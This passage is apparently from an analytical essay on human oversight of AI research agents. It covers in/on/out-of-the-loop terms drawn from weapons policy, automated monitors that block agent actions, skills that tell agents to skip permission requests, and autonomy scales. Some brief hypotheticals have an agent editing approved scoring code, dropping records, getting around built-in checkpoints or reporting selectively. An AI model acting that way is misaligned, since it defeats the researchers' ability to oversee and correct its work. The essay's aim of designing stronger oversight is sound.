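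Some research systems already separate generating from selecting. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain-imaging data. One stage identifies candidate datasets, tools and workflows and records them in a ledger. In a later stage, a human researcher, a critic or an automated evaluation program approves, revises or blocks the plan. The ledger lets a reviewer see which options the system identified, but not any that it missed.

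Endsley and Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task at various levels of automation. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This result is a reason to doubt that decision support is the best arrangement for hypotheses just because it draws on two sources of ideas.

That result is a reason for caution, but it probably doesn't transfer directly to research. The situation in the task kept changing while people considered their options, whereas a list of hypotheses can wait an hour. Task performance is also a poor measure of the harm from overlooking an important idea. A laboratory could avoid some of the trouble with joint work by having the researcher write down five hypotheses before looking at the agent's 40, and then merging the lists. Endsley and Kaber's abstract doesn't report a test of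 that arrangement, so the idea that it would help is only a sensible guess.

A separate generating function suits research better, especially for hypotheses and designs. It also helps in analysis, where someone has to think of other explanations for a result before choosing among them. The rest of the 1999 taxonomy suits research less well because monitoring combines acquiring information with part of its interpretation. A researcher needs to know whether a false finding came from missing runs or from misreading complete ones.

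The easiest solution is to keep the four functions from 2000 and write two entries in each selecting cell, one for who generated the options and one for who chose. In the hypothesis row, the first entry would be "agent and researcher, separately" and the second "researcher, from a shortlist". The shortlist must include the researcher's own ideas, or the agent could filter them out again.

### Who may stop the work

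*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) builds on the four-function model but adds a distinction that both taxonomies lack, between the party who performs an activity and the party with authority over it. Different parties may be responsible for generating a hypothesis, selecting it, authorizing an experiment and stopping that experiment. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet tested whether using it improves research.

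AI research systems divide control between humans and agents in different ways. In Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and a human scientist chooses which ones to test in experiments. In the Virtual Lab, a human researcher sets the objective and can redirect the work, while an AI agent acting as principal investigator leads the other agents' discussions. In AutoResearchClaw, AI agents can move between stages on their own, but at certain checkpoints a human researcher decides whether they proceed.

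Zheng and colleagues point out that a critic agent may find a problem but lack the authority to stop the work. Suppose the laboratory adds such a critic, and it notices that the scoring code counts every polite answer as agreement. The grid puts starting runs at level 8, so the remaining experiments go ahead while the researcher sleeps. The laboratory could let the critic pause the runs but require the researcher's approval to restart them. A false alarm would then lose a few hours of computing time, and a real fault would spoil fewer runs.

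## In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

A critic agent that can pause runs overnight takes over part of the researcher's job, and three phrases are commonly used to describe the researcher's remaining role. A person is in the loop if they must act before the machine does, on the loop if they watch and can stop it, and out of the loop if the machine works without anybody taking part. The phrases are easier to remember than ten levels, but they don't specify which loop.

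### Origins in weapons policy

People already used these phrases for military robots when Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the US government's first policy on the subject. The policy never uses the word "loop", but Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matches its terms to the "loop" phrases.

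| Loop term | Term in the US policy | What the weapon may do |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Attack only the targets that a person has selected |
| On the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Select and attack targets while a person oversees it and can stop it |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Select and attack targets with no further input from a person |

US policy treats a supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, because it selects its own targets whether or not anybody is watching. Human Rights Watch instead gives supervised weapons their own category, but counts a weapon as effectively out of the loop if the supervision is too limited. It cites a warning from Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported such weapons, that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

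Even a person in the loop may control less than the phrase suggests. Under the 2012 policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets and choose when to fire, provided that a person selects the target. The definition covers some "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on their targets without further guidance from the operator. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the earlier policy, adds that a person may select a specific group of targets, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model.

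A similar limit would help in research. A researcher who approves 20 listed runs has selected the experiments, but one who approves "any useful test of honesty" has left the selection to the agent.

American military vocabulary is still changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as "human in the loop" because a human initiates actions, and it envisions later systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", a phrase that does not specify which decisions are critical. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on weapons autonomy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel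 más amplio para la IA*. A month later, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI use a different set of three: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. All three keep people involved in overseeing the system. A person in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it. In the law firm Freshfields' summary, the choice among the three depends on the system's intended use and risks.

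A person in command may be far from individual decisions. A laboratory head who forbids agents to experiment on real users is in command of that choice, even if they never look at a run.

### Matching the phrases to the ten levels

The weapons vocabulary and Sheridan and Verplank's scale developed separately, so matching them takes some judgment. At levels 1 to 5, nothing happens until a person acts, so the person is in the loop. At level 6, the person can veto an action before it starts, which puts them on the loop if they have enough time to use the veto. At level 10, the machine acts without involving the person, so the person is out of the loop.

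It is debatable whether levels 7 to 9 count as on the loop, because the machine acts before the person hears about it. If being on the loop only requires the power to override, a stop button might be enough at any of these levels. The Department of Defense has a stricter test for a supervised weapon, which operators must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when it malfunctions.

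Under the stricter test, a person is on the loop for an action only if

h + u + s < d,

where h is the time until they hear about the action, u is the time they need to understand it, s is the time it takes to stop it, and d is the time until the damage becomes unacceptable. The level affects h, but the other three depend on the task and the person.

Suppose an agent working at level 7 sends a message whenever it starts a six-hour training run that costs $20. The researcher reads the message an hour later, takes ten minutes to notice a mistake and stops the run. The mistake has cost about $4 by then, so the researcher was on the loop. If the agent, still at level 7, instead sends a faulty model's answers to 500 real users, the job may take a few seconds, and an equally prompt message arrives too late for the researcher to stop it.

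| Level | On the loop if | Out of the loop if |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The researcher can read the plan and object in time | The veto period ends before anyone could read the plan |
| 7 | The message arrives while stopping the run still helps | The message arrives after the damage |
| 8 | The researcher checks the log often enough to catch a bad run | Nobody thinks to ask |
| 9 | An alarm outside the agent's control alerts the researcher | The researcher hears only what the agent chooses to report |

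The stricter test is better for research because a stop button is useless to someone who doesn't know they need to press it. It also requires a laboratory to estimate how quickly each type of action could do damage, rather than assume that assigning a level puts the researcher on the loop.

The laboratory also has to plan for a lost connection. Under the 2012 Department of Defense policy, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select new targets by itself if it loses contact with its operator. Similarly, if the researcher's stop button goes offline, a research agent could finish its current run and start no others.

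### Present but no longer following the work

In research on automation, "out of the loop" also describes a person who is formally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing. This is the sense in "out-of-the-loop performance problem", the finding that people who only monitor automation notice its failures late and take over badly.

Long tasks make it hard to keep the situation awareness that supervision requires, according to *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026). An agent might change an evaluation criterion or drop incomplete records, and either choice could alter a study's conclusion. Evidence of such a choice may be scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files, so a researcher with access to all of them can still miss it.

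A person's formal position does not determine how well they understand what the agent is doing. A researcher who approves 40 plans after skimming them is in the loop, but may have little idea what the agent is about to do. A colleague who reads the logs carefully the next morning may understand the runs better than the researcher does, despite having had no chance to stop them. It is clearer to use "out of the loop" only for the formal position and to say plainly when a supervisor has lost track.

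A supervisor given more machines to oversee can lose track of them, even though the supervisor's formal position hasn't changed. In its review of the 2012 policy, Human Rights Watch asks whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment, which the policy requires but does not define. The operator could override any of the twelve but might not be able to follow them all.

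### Four loops in a research project

The phrases are incomplete unless the writer specifies which loop they refer to. A research agent works in several loops at once, with shorter ones nested inside longer ones. The table shows where the researcher in the running example stands relative to four of these loops, using the automation profile from the previous section and assuming 200 tool calls per experiment.

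| Loop | One cycle | How often it happens | The researcher's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The agent runs a command and reads the result | 60,000 times, about once every three seconds | Out, because nobody could read the log at that speed |
| Experiment | The agent starts a run, collects the answers and scores them | 300 times, about once every ten minutes | On while watching the log with a stop button at hand, otherwise out |
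| Project | The agent goes from hypotheses to a report | Once in 48 hours | In, because the researcher picks the hypotheses, approves the scoring code and decides the verdicts |
| Research program | The laboratory chooses its next question and decides whether to use the agent again | Perhaps once a month | In, along with whoever else runs the laboratory |

All three phrases therefore describe the same researcher on the same day. A laboratory that advertises "a human in the loop" could mean that someone approves every command, or that someone chose the topic a month ago.

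The researcher's place in the experiment loop also changes with the time of day. Suppose they spend all 10 hours of review time watching the log during the 48-hour project. If the 300 runs start at even intervals, about 62 start while the researcher is watching, so the researcher is "on the loop" for about a fifth of the experiments.

A person in an outer loop can still control the inner ones through rules. The researcher affects all 300 runs by approving the scoring code once. But if the agent edits the code during run 12, the approved rule no longer applies to the later runs, and the researcher may not find out until the project ends. The laboratory could prevent this by locking the file or having the computing system pause the runs whenever the file changes.

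US weapons policy has an outer loop like this. With some exceptions, the 2023 Department of Defense policy requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military starts using it. They take no part in individual attacks. They must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A laboratory could similarly let its approval of a research plan expire when the agent changes the model, the data or the scoring rule.

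Conversely, an assistant might approve every command the agent runs but have no say in which question it studies. The assistant is in the innermost loop but out of the outer ones, so they could stop the agent from deleting a file but not from wasting 48 hours on a pointless project.

### Instructions not to ask

Coding agents often ask for permission within the tool-call loop, before they run a command or change a file. Users can switch off many of these requests, and an instruction file can also tell the agent to skip them. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, studied 1.53 million English-language "skills", which are sets of instructions that people share and reuse. They estimate that about 88,000 of them, or one in 17, tell the agent to act with less human oversight. Of these instructions, 70.1% apply unconditionally, rather than only in a setting such as automated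 testing.

Sanko and Tian labelled a sample of the instructions by hand. Of those that loosened oversight, about 34% used a command option that suppresses permission requests or overrides a safeguard, 27% told the agent to proceed without confirmation, and 16% told it to keep going when it might otherwise stop. In 1.5%, the decision in the outer loop to start the skill counted as approval for every step inside that loop.

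People also write instructions that increase oversight. Among the lines that Sanko and Tian selected for containing phrases such as "without asking", 36.4% tightened oversight and 13.3% loosened it. The estimate of 88,000 is rough because it relies on a classifier that found 61% of the loosening lines in a test. The estimate also counts instructions in public files, not how often users approve requests, interrupt an agent or switch the requests off, and many of these skills may get little use.

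Still, the study shows how a person's place in the loop can change without anyone deciding to change it. The researcher might copy a skill for running training jobs and overlook a line such as "don't stop between tasks". An agent that used to wait for approval before each experiment might then run them without asking.

Whether an agent waits for human approval depends on what enforces the wait. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints built into the software that runs the agent from checkpoints that exist only because an instruction asks for them. A skill can remove an instruction-based checkpoint by contradicting the instruction. The agent has to find a way around a built-in checkpoint, though some skills suggest one. For important decisions, such as changing the scoring code, a laboratory should therefore enforce approval with software that the agent can't change.

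### When the watcher is a machine

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions, or nearly 700 a day.

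Another automated system examined the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week. Mint adds that these went to further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reached people each week, or about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

For a single action, the monitor is in the loop and people are out of it. This is hard to avoid at such a scale. Spending one second on each of a billion decisions would keep about 1,600 people busy full-time for a month. Reading all 100,000 flagged transcripts is more feasible. At five minutes each, it would take about 210 people one 40-hour week. Sending only 50 to people is therefore partly a choice about cost, although it may be sensible if most of the flags are false alarms.

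The monitoring system also has a level of automation. It blocks actions without waiting for a person, and together with the automated review it determines which cases people see. From the reviewers' point of view, this is close to level 9. They are in the loop only for the 50 cases that reach them.

People are more involved in some of Anthropic's other loops. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company, so people still take part in that step. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, but people can supervise a project without seeing each action.

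US weapons policy would not count a software monitor as the person on the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the latest policy drops the word "human" before "operator" but still defines an operator as a person. Research laboratories could usefully adopt the same definition, so that "on the loop" always refers to a person and any software monitor has to be reported separately.

The same low rate of blocked decisions could occur at very different levels of safety. Suppose all 21,000 blocks were correct. If the agents made 22,000 harmful decisions in August, the monitor caught about 95% of them. If they made 220,000, it caught fewer than 10%. The block rate would be one in 47,000 either way. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that existing data, mostly tests of what AI systems can do, may not show whether oversight is keeping pace with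 automated research. They propose metrics to track this, and a monitor's miss rate would be especially useful.

People could look for misses by reading a random sample of transcripts that the monitor didn't flag. If they read 300 and found no problems, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unflagged transcripts had a problem they would recognise. But showing that the rate was below one in 47,000 would take about 141,000 clean transcripts. Planting harmful actions in a safe test environment would be quicker. If the monitor caught 150 out of 200, its catch rate for actions of that type would be 75%, give or take about six percentage points. Real failures might be harder to spot than planted ones, so this estimate could be too high.

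A monitor that catches dangerous actions well may still miss bad research. Sun and colleagues tested eight language models on records of real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The models saw only the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures, even with a tool that organised the evidence for them. The sessions were programming tasks, and the result can't be used to judge Anthropic's monitors, because those look for threats.

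In the running example, scoring code that counts every polite answer as agreement poses no security risk, so a security monitor would have no reason to block it. The laboratory would need either the researcher or a critic agent tested on known scoring errors to check the scoring separately.

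## Autonomy scales made for AI research

The earlier schemes came from work on robots, air traffic control and weapons. Since 2025, researchers have also made scales for AI research, or for AI agents in general. Some give a whole system one level, while others rate each task or stage. They also differ in whether they measure who does the work or who can correct it. These two measures can give different results, because an agent might run all 300 experiments in a project while the researcher can still stop, inspect or repeat any of them.

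### One level for the whole system

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, has five levels, from L0 to L4. Ross King, a pioneer of robot scientists, uses six levels in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. A third scale has three roles: tool, analyst and scientist. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), attribute this scale to a 2025 survey by Zheng and others, which is separate from the 2026 framework by Zheng, Pan and Lan. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), define five levels by the user's role.

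| The AI's part, roughly | *AutoResearch AI* | *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | Zheng and others (2025) | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or ordinary calculations | L0: human only | 0: no scientific autonomy | No role | No level |
| Helps with single tasks | L1: human-led, AI-assisted | 1: task autonomy | Tool | 1: user as operator |
| Does larger parts while a person steers or checks | L2: human-verified, AI-executed | 2: workflow autonomy | Analyst | 2: user as collaborator; 3: user as consultant |
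| Runs most of the work within limits that a person sets | L3: AI-led, human-assisted | 3: closed-loop autonomy; 4: research-programme autonomy | Analyst or scientist | 4: user as approver |
| Needs nobody for ordinary progress | L4: AI-autonomous | 5: open-ended autonomy | Scientist | 5: user as observer |

The rows match only roughly because a step up means something different on each scale.

*AutoResearch AI* distinguishes its levels mainly by who carries out the research and who checks it. At L1 the AI gives limited help, such as summarizing papers. At L2 it takes over execution, such as editing files and running analyses, but people decide which lines of work to continue and whether the results are valid. At L3 it also takes over routine checking, including rejecting weak ideas, and people mainly handle exceptions. At L4 it can finish an ordinary project without human help, although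 an institution may still audit the project.

On King's scale, a level 1 system performs one task. A level 2 system links several tasks, but people repeatedly select, approve or carry information between them. At level 3, the system chooses its own experiments within a fixed question. At level 4, it also forms smaller questions within a broad field, and at level 5, it identifies the important problems itself.

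The three roles are defined by the kind of work an agent does. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) summarizes them as a tool that carries out defined tasks under direct supervision, an analyst that conducts analysis within limits people set, and a scientist that formulates hypotheses and proposes new lines of inquiry. Above the first role, the ladder includes very little about human correction, so an agent that proposes hypotheses would be a scientist whether or not a person could reject them.

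The agent in the running example has a different place on each scale. Under the automation profile in the grid, the researcher picks the hypotheses, approves the scoring code and decides the verdicts. That puts the agent at L2 in *AutoResearch AI* and at level 2 on King's scale. But it generated 40 hypotheses by itself, so it is arguably a scientist on the three-role ladder. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the researcher would be somewhere between a collaborator and a consultant.

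### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. On this view, autonomy doesn't have to rise with capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its software makes it consult the user before every action, and a weak agent can have a lot if it works alone on a simple task.

To show this, they describe five versions of one agent, with the same model, tools, computer and request. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 3, the agent asks the user which literature to explore and checks its references with them. At level 4, it asks for passwords when it needs them, skips articles it still can't open, and chooses a dataset by itself.

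The table gives the controls that the user keeps at each level. The examples in the last column come from the laboratory's project.

| User's role | What the user can still do | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Plan and direct the whole task | The researcher plans the experiments and asks the agent for pieces of code |
| 2: Collaborator | Edit the plan, divide the tasks and take over the agent's work | The researcher rewrites the scoring rule while the agent prepares the data |
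| 3: Consultant | Pause the agent, comment and request changes, but perhaps not edit or take over | The researcher asks for a test with a user who disputes a correct answer, and the agent revises the plan |
| 4: Approver | Remove obstacles and approve or reject consequential actions | The agent asks for a yes before it changes the scoring rule, but not before it chooses the tests |
| 5: Observer | Read the logs and switch off the whole agent | The researcher can end the project but can't correct one run |

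This scale comes closest to measuring who can correct the work. It also shows a weakness in relying on the researcher's ability to turn the system off. At level 5 the off-switch is the only control, so a researcher who notices one bad scoring rule must either tolerate it or turn the whole system off.

The word "approver" is easy to misread. At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the machine waits for approval before it acts. Feng and colleagues' approver sees only the obstacles and the actions that somebody marked as consequential, so many decisions may go ahead without approval. Their user can also be another AI system, so a laboratory could truthfully say that its agent has an approver even if no person approves anything.

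King also separates autonomy from capability, and asks for separate reports on generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk. He points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (2025) combines autonomy and capability in one scale. Its level 3 is comparable to an undergraduate or master's student, level 4 approaches a PhD or professor, and level 5 outperforms humans and does not need them. That scale has no clear place for an agent that has a professor's skill but waits for approval, an arrangement a careful laboratory might want.

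A laboratory may also have good reasons to stop below the top level. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) presents a scale for large national facilities that many research teams share. It favors levels 3 and 4 and rejects level 5 because failures at these facilities are expensive and the experiments vary too much.

The test Feng and colleagues propose doesn't fit their definition very well. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a threshold, a user gives it more help in each round until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

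If the threshold is 80% and the running example's agent scores 85% alone, the test would put it at level 5, even if its normal software requires approval for every change to the scoring rule. If the evaluator raised the threshold to 90%, the same agent would drop to level 4 or lower. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to a design choice.

The other proposal, an autonomy certificate, fits better. A developer would submit evidence that an agent never exceeds a certain level of autonomy, an outside body would test the claim, and the developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. For a supervisor, this limit matters more than how much help the agent needs to pass a test. A researcher wants to know whether the agent will ask before changing the scoring rule, even when it could manage without asking.

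### One system at two levels

Even well-known systems get different levels on different published scales. *AutoResearch AI* lists The AI Scientist under L2, while Ding and colleagues place it at L4 on a scale from L0 to L5.

Part of the difference comes from how the scales number their levels. In Ding and colleagues' scale, an L2 system completes one stage, an L3 system chains several together, and an L4 system feeds its results back into its next step. L5 is open-ended research, which they treat as an aspiration. *AutoResearch AI* has no separate level for a long chain of stages, and its L4 is a system that can finish research without routine human help.

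The rest of the difference comes from how the two surveys define autonomy, and it would remain even if they agreed on every fact about The AI Scientist. The system uses earlier results to decide what to do next, so it meets Ding and colleagues' condition for L4. *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2 because people still have to judge whether its results are valid and new, and says explicitly that pipeline length alone doesn't make a system L3.

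Ding and colleagues reduce the gap by splitting L4 into mechanical and validated loops. A loop is mechanical if an internal score triggers the next step. It is validated if an outside check, such as a physical measurement, determines whether the system revises its hypothesis. They class seven of the nine systems they code L4 as mechanical, including The AI Scientist.

*Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesizes inorganic materials, as a demonstration of level 5. But King calls A-Lab a self-driving laboratory, meaning one that chooses and runs experiments within a defined domain. That description fits level 3 on his scale, because people have already fixed the question and the range of possible experiments.

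Two people may disagree even when they use the same scale. Ding and colleagues had a second coder label ten randomly chosen systems without seeing the first coder's labels. The two coders agreed on the autonomy level for only half of the systems, though they agreed on which materials the developers had released, such as code and prompts, for 90%.

The first coder read full papers while the second read only abstracts, so some of the disagreement may come from missing information. With only ten systems, the result is also compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. But even as a rough figure, 50% isn't reassuring, because two coders choosing randomly and evenly among L2, L3 and L4 would agree a third of the time. Ding and colleagues therefore treat their levels as coarse labels.

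### Five axes instead of one level

Ding and colleagues derive their levels from five axes, which are more informative than the level itself:

- **Initiative:** who selects the problem or the next action.
- **Judgment:** who decides whether a result is new, valid and sufficiently supported.
- **Execution:** whether the system runs tools and experiments without approval for each step.
- **Iteration:** whether the system revises its hypotheses in response to results.
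- **Accountability:** whether the developers disclose the records, settings and human interventions behind a result.

The next table applies the axes to The AI Scientist and to the agent in the running example. The entries for The AI Scientist are based on Ding and colleagues' coding and the description in *AutoResearch AI*.

| Axis | The AI Scientist | The running example |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | People supply a topic and a code template, and the system proposes ideas | The laboratory sets the question, the agent proposes hypotheses and the researcher picks |
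| Judgment | An automated reviewer scores the papers, but people must decide whether the findings are sound | The agent recommends verdicts and the researcher decides |
| Execution | The system runs experiments without approval for each one | The agent runs experiments under an approved plan |
| Iteration | Results feed back through internal scores | The agent may repeat crashed runs, but needs the researcher to change the hypotheses |
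| Accountability | The developers released code, prompts, random seeds and execution records | The agent keeps a full log and lists findings missing from the draft |

The two scales disagree about The AI Scientist because they emphasize different axes. *AutoResearch AI* gives most weight to judgment, which people retain, while Ding and colleagues' L4 depends on iteration, which the system performs. If a laboratory published all five entries, readers could see both facts without having to decide which scale is right.

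Ding and colleagues tested agreement on the overall level, so nobody has shown that coders would agree better on the axes. The 90% agreement on released materials suggests that coders might agree on accountability, which depends on similar facts. Judgment would probably be harder to code, because if an automated reviewer scores a paper and a person glances at the score, coders could credit either with judging it.

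Initiative, execution and iteration mainly describe who chooses or does the work. Judgment and accountability are more closely related to correcting mistakes, but neither is enough to ensure that mistakes can be corrected. A researcher may have the final judgment on a result after the agent has deleted the data needed to correct it. Full disclosure may let an outsider find the mistake a year later, which helps science but doesn't help a laboratory that has already acted on the result.

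Each axis also needs a separate entry for each stage, because one entry for the whole system would again hide differences between stages. A person might have all the initiative in choosing hypotheses and none in choosing statistical tests.

### Epoch AI's task list

Rating tasks separately avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks in frontier AI research, grouped into six categories. O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, describes tasks too broadly for this purpose. One of its tasks for computer scientists, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could cover almost anything an AI researcher does.

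Epoch AI's list is much more specific. Its "Run" category includes monitoring experiments, keeping computing clusters healthy and keeping AI services available to users. The list further divides monitoring into tasks such as catching problems during a training run. Epoch AI divided a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions for work that requires researchers to have "taste", such as deciding whether a training method deserves a larger trial.

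Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. The examples here apply the rubric to writing the scoring code.

| Rating | AI's part in the task | Writing the scoring code |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes it alone |
| 1: marginal | AI is occasionally convenient | The researcher asks how a function works |
| 2: assists | AI speeds up or improves parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | The researcher writes the main program and the agent fills in small pieces |
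| 3: collaborates | AI does large parts under close direction | The agent writes several parts, and the researcher makes the decisions and joins them |
| 4: leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The agent writes and tests the program, and the researcher corrects and approves it |
| 5: autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent writes the program and starts using it |

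The rubric mainly measures who does the work. Levels 4 and 5 also differ in human involvement, but a rating of 4 doesn't measure how good that involvement is. A rater could give the same 4 whether the researcher approved 400 lines of scoring code without reading them or tested the code on 50 answers first, because in both cases the agent did most of the work and a person approved it.

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and invites others to correct the list. It also warns that automated research may not resemble human research. For example, AI systems might share results without writing memos, so a low rating for memo writing wouldn't necessarily show that people were still important. The list is more useful for describing current research jobs than for measuring how close research is to full automation.

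### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic applied this rubric to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. The company's R&D Automation Index gives the share of its AI research and development at each "automation level" (AL). The levels are the same as Epoch AI's ratings, so AL4 means the company's Claude models lead the task.

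Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reports. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. It follows that more than 64% was at exactly AL3, where AI does large parts under close human direction. AL5 would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

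Some coverage made the AI's part sound larger. The title of Ghaffary's article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, uses the verb "drives" and doesn't mention human involvement. In Epoch AI's rubric, a person still supervises, corrects and approves work that AI "leads".

Reporting the share of work at each level avoids the problem with averaging levels, but the share depends on how the work is measured. Suppose the agent in the running example leads only the execution stage, which takes 40 of the project's 48 hours. AI then leads 83% of the project by hours but 20% by number of stages.

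The index also comes from the company it measures. Mint reports that Anthropic built it by examining internal work records, including Slack messages. A company might overrate its own product's part in the work. The records might also leave out decisions people made in conversation and never wrote down.

The February figure reduces the first worry somewhat. Anthropic gave AL4 to less than 1% of the work that month, and if it used the same method for both months, a constant bias that small couldn't explain the rise to 26%. A changing bias could explain part of it, for instance if employees began to describe more of their work as Claude's. Outside raters could check this by scoring a random sample of the same records without seeing Anthropic's ratings.

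A month after Anthropic published the index, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still reported the August reading. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, and a second reading would show whether the rise continued.

More recently, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and had access to unpublished results and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, and that progress didn't yet depend on fully autonomous contributions.

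This broadly agrees with the index, in which most of the work is at AL3 and none is at AL5, but it is only a limited check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely more on METR's judgment.

METR's estimate also measures speed. Research could go twice as fast because people direct better assistants, or because they stop checking the assistants' work. Measured progress would look similar in both cases until somebody found the mistakes.

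### Levels for separate stages

The team that developed the language model *ZGCM-1* also rated its own work by task. Nine core contributors each rated 11 kinds of task, and the team then agreed on one level for each kind.

| Level | What the AI does | Where the team put its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L1: basic assistance | Helps with steps while people direct and carry out the work | None |
| L2: partial automation | Carries out procedures that people specify, while people handle exceptions | Designing the model's architecture; designing its learning algorithm |
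| L3: conditional autonomy | Adapts and manages routine work, but people approve consequential decisions | The other seven tasks |
| L4: high autonomy | Plans, executes and repeats work within objectives and limits that people set | Experimentation and monitoring; deployment engineering |
| L5: full autonomy | Also identifies research objectives and coordinates work across stages | None |

Rating the whole project at one level would have hidden the most useful result, the gap between design and execution. The agents could launch experiments, diagnose failures from the logs and change settings by themselves. In one case they sped up training considerably after studying how the storage system moved data. But neither design task received a rating above L3, and only one of the 99 ratings was L5.

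These ratings are the impressions of nine colleagues who built the system together and may share the same biases. *ZGCM-1* describes them as judgments rather than standardized measurements and warns against reading much into small differences between averages. The gap between L2 and L4 is harder to dismiss because nobody rated either design task as high as the team's final level for experimentation.

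This scale includes correction at L3, where people approve the consequential decisions. At L4 their approval is no longer required, and they keep control through the objectives and limits they set beforehand. The L4 definition doesn't cover whether they can still stop a run or reverse a result. Two teams could both move experimentation from L3 to L4 by removing the approval step, even if only one of them added a stop button and automatic checks.

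The Agents4Science 2025 conference also asked about stages separately, using a checklist on which authors declared AI's involvement in the hypothesis, design, analysis and writing. This is more useful than a statement that AI "contributed to the paper", because a reader can see whether AI chose the question or polished the sentences. But the checklist only records who did the work, as authors remember or choose to describe it. If they declare that AI did most of the analysis, a reader still can't tell whether an author checked it or could have found a mistake.

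### Who can still correct it

Hours of work are an even simpler measure than levels, and they show that agents can work far more hours than people while still depending on them for input. In an October 2026 study of its own workforce, Anthropic found that by August the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

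Waiting doesn't prove that people had control, either, because someone who types "continue" without reading ends the wait just as someone who finds an error does. The Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes the same study's estimate that reading all the output from interactive Claude sessions could take more than half the working week in some teams. Those teams probably don't read everything, so some of their input must rest on partial knowledge.

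Two laboratories could have the same ratings but very different chances of fixing a mistake. Suppose both let an agent lead the running example at AL4, and both discover on the last day that the scoring code counts every polite answer as agreement. The first laboratory saved the models' answers, so it can score them again for perhaps $50. The second saved only the final scores, so it has to repeat all 300 experiments at $20 each. This would cost $6,000 and take another two days, which it may not have.

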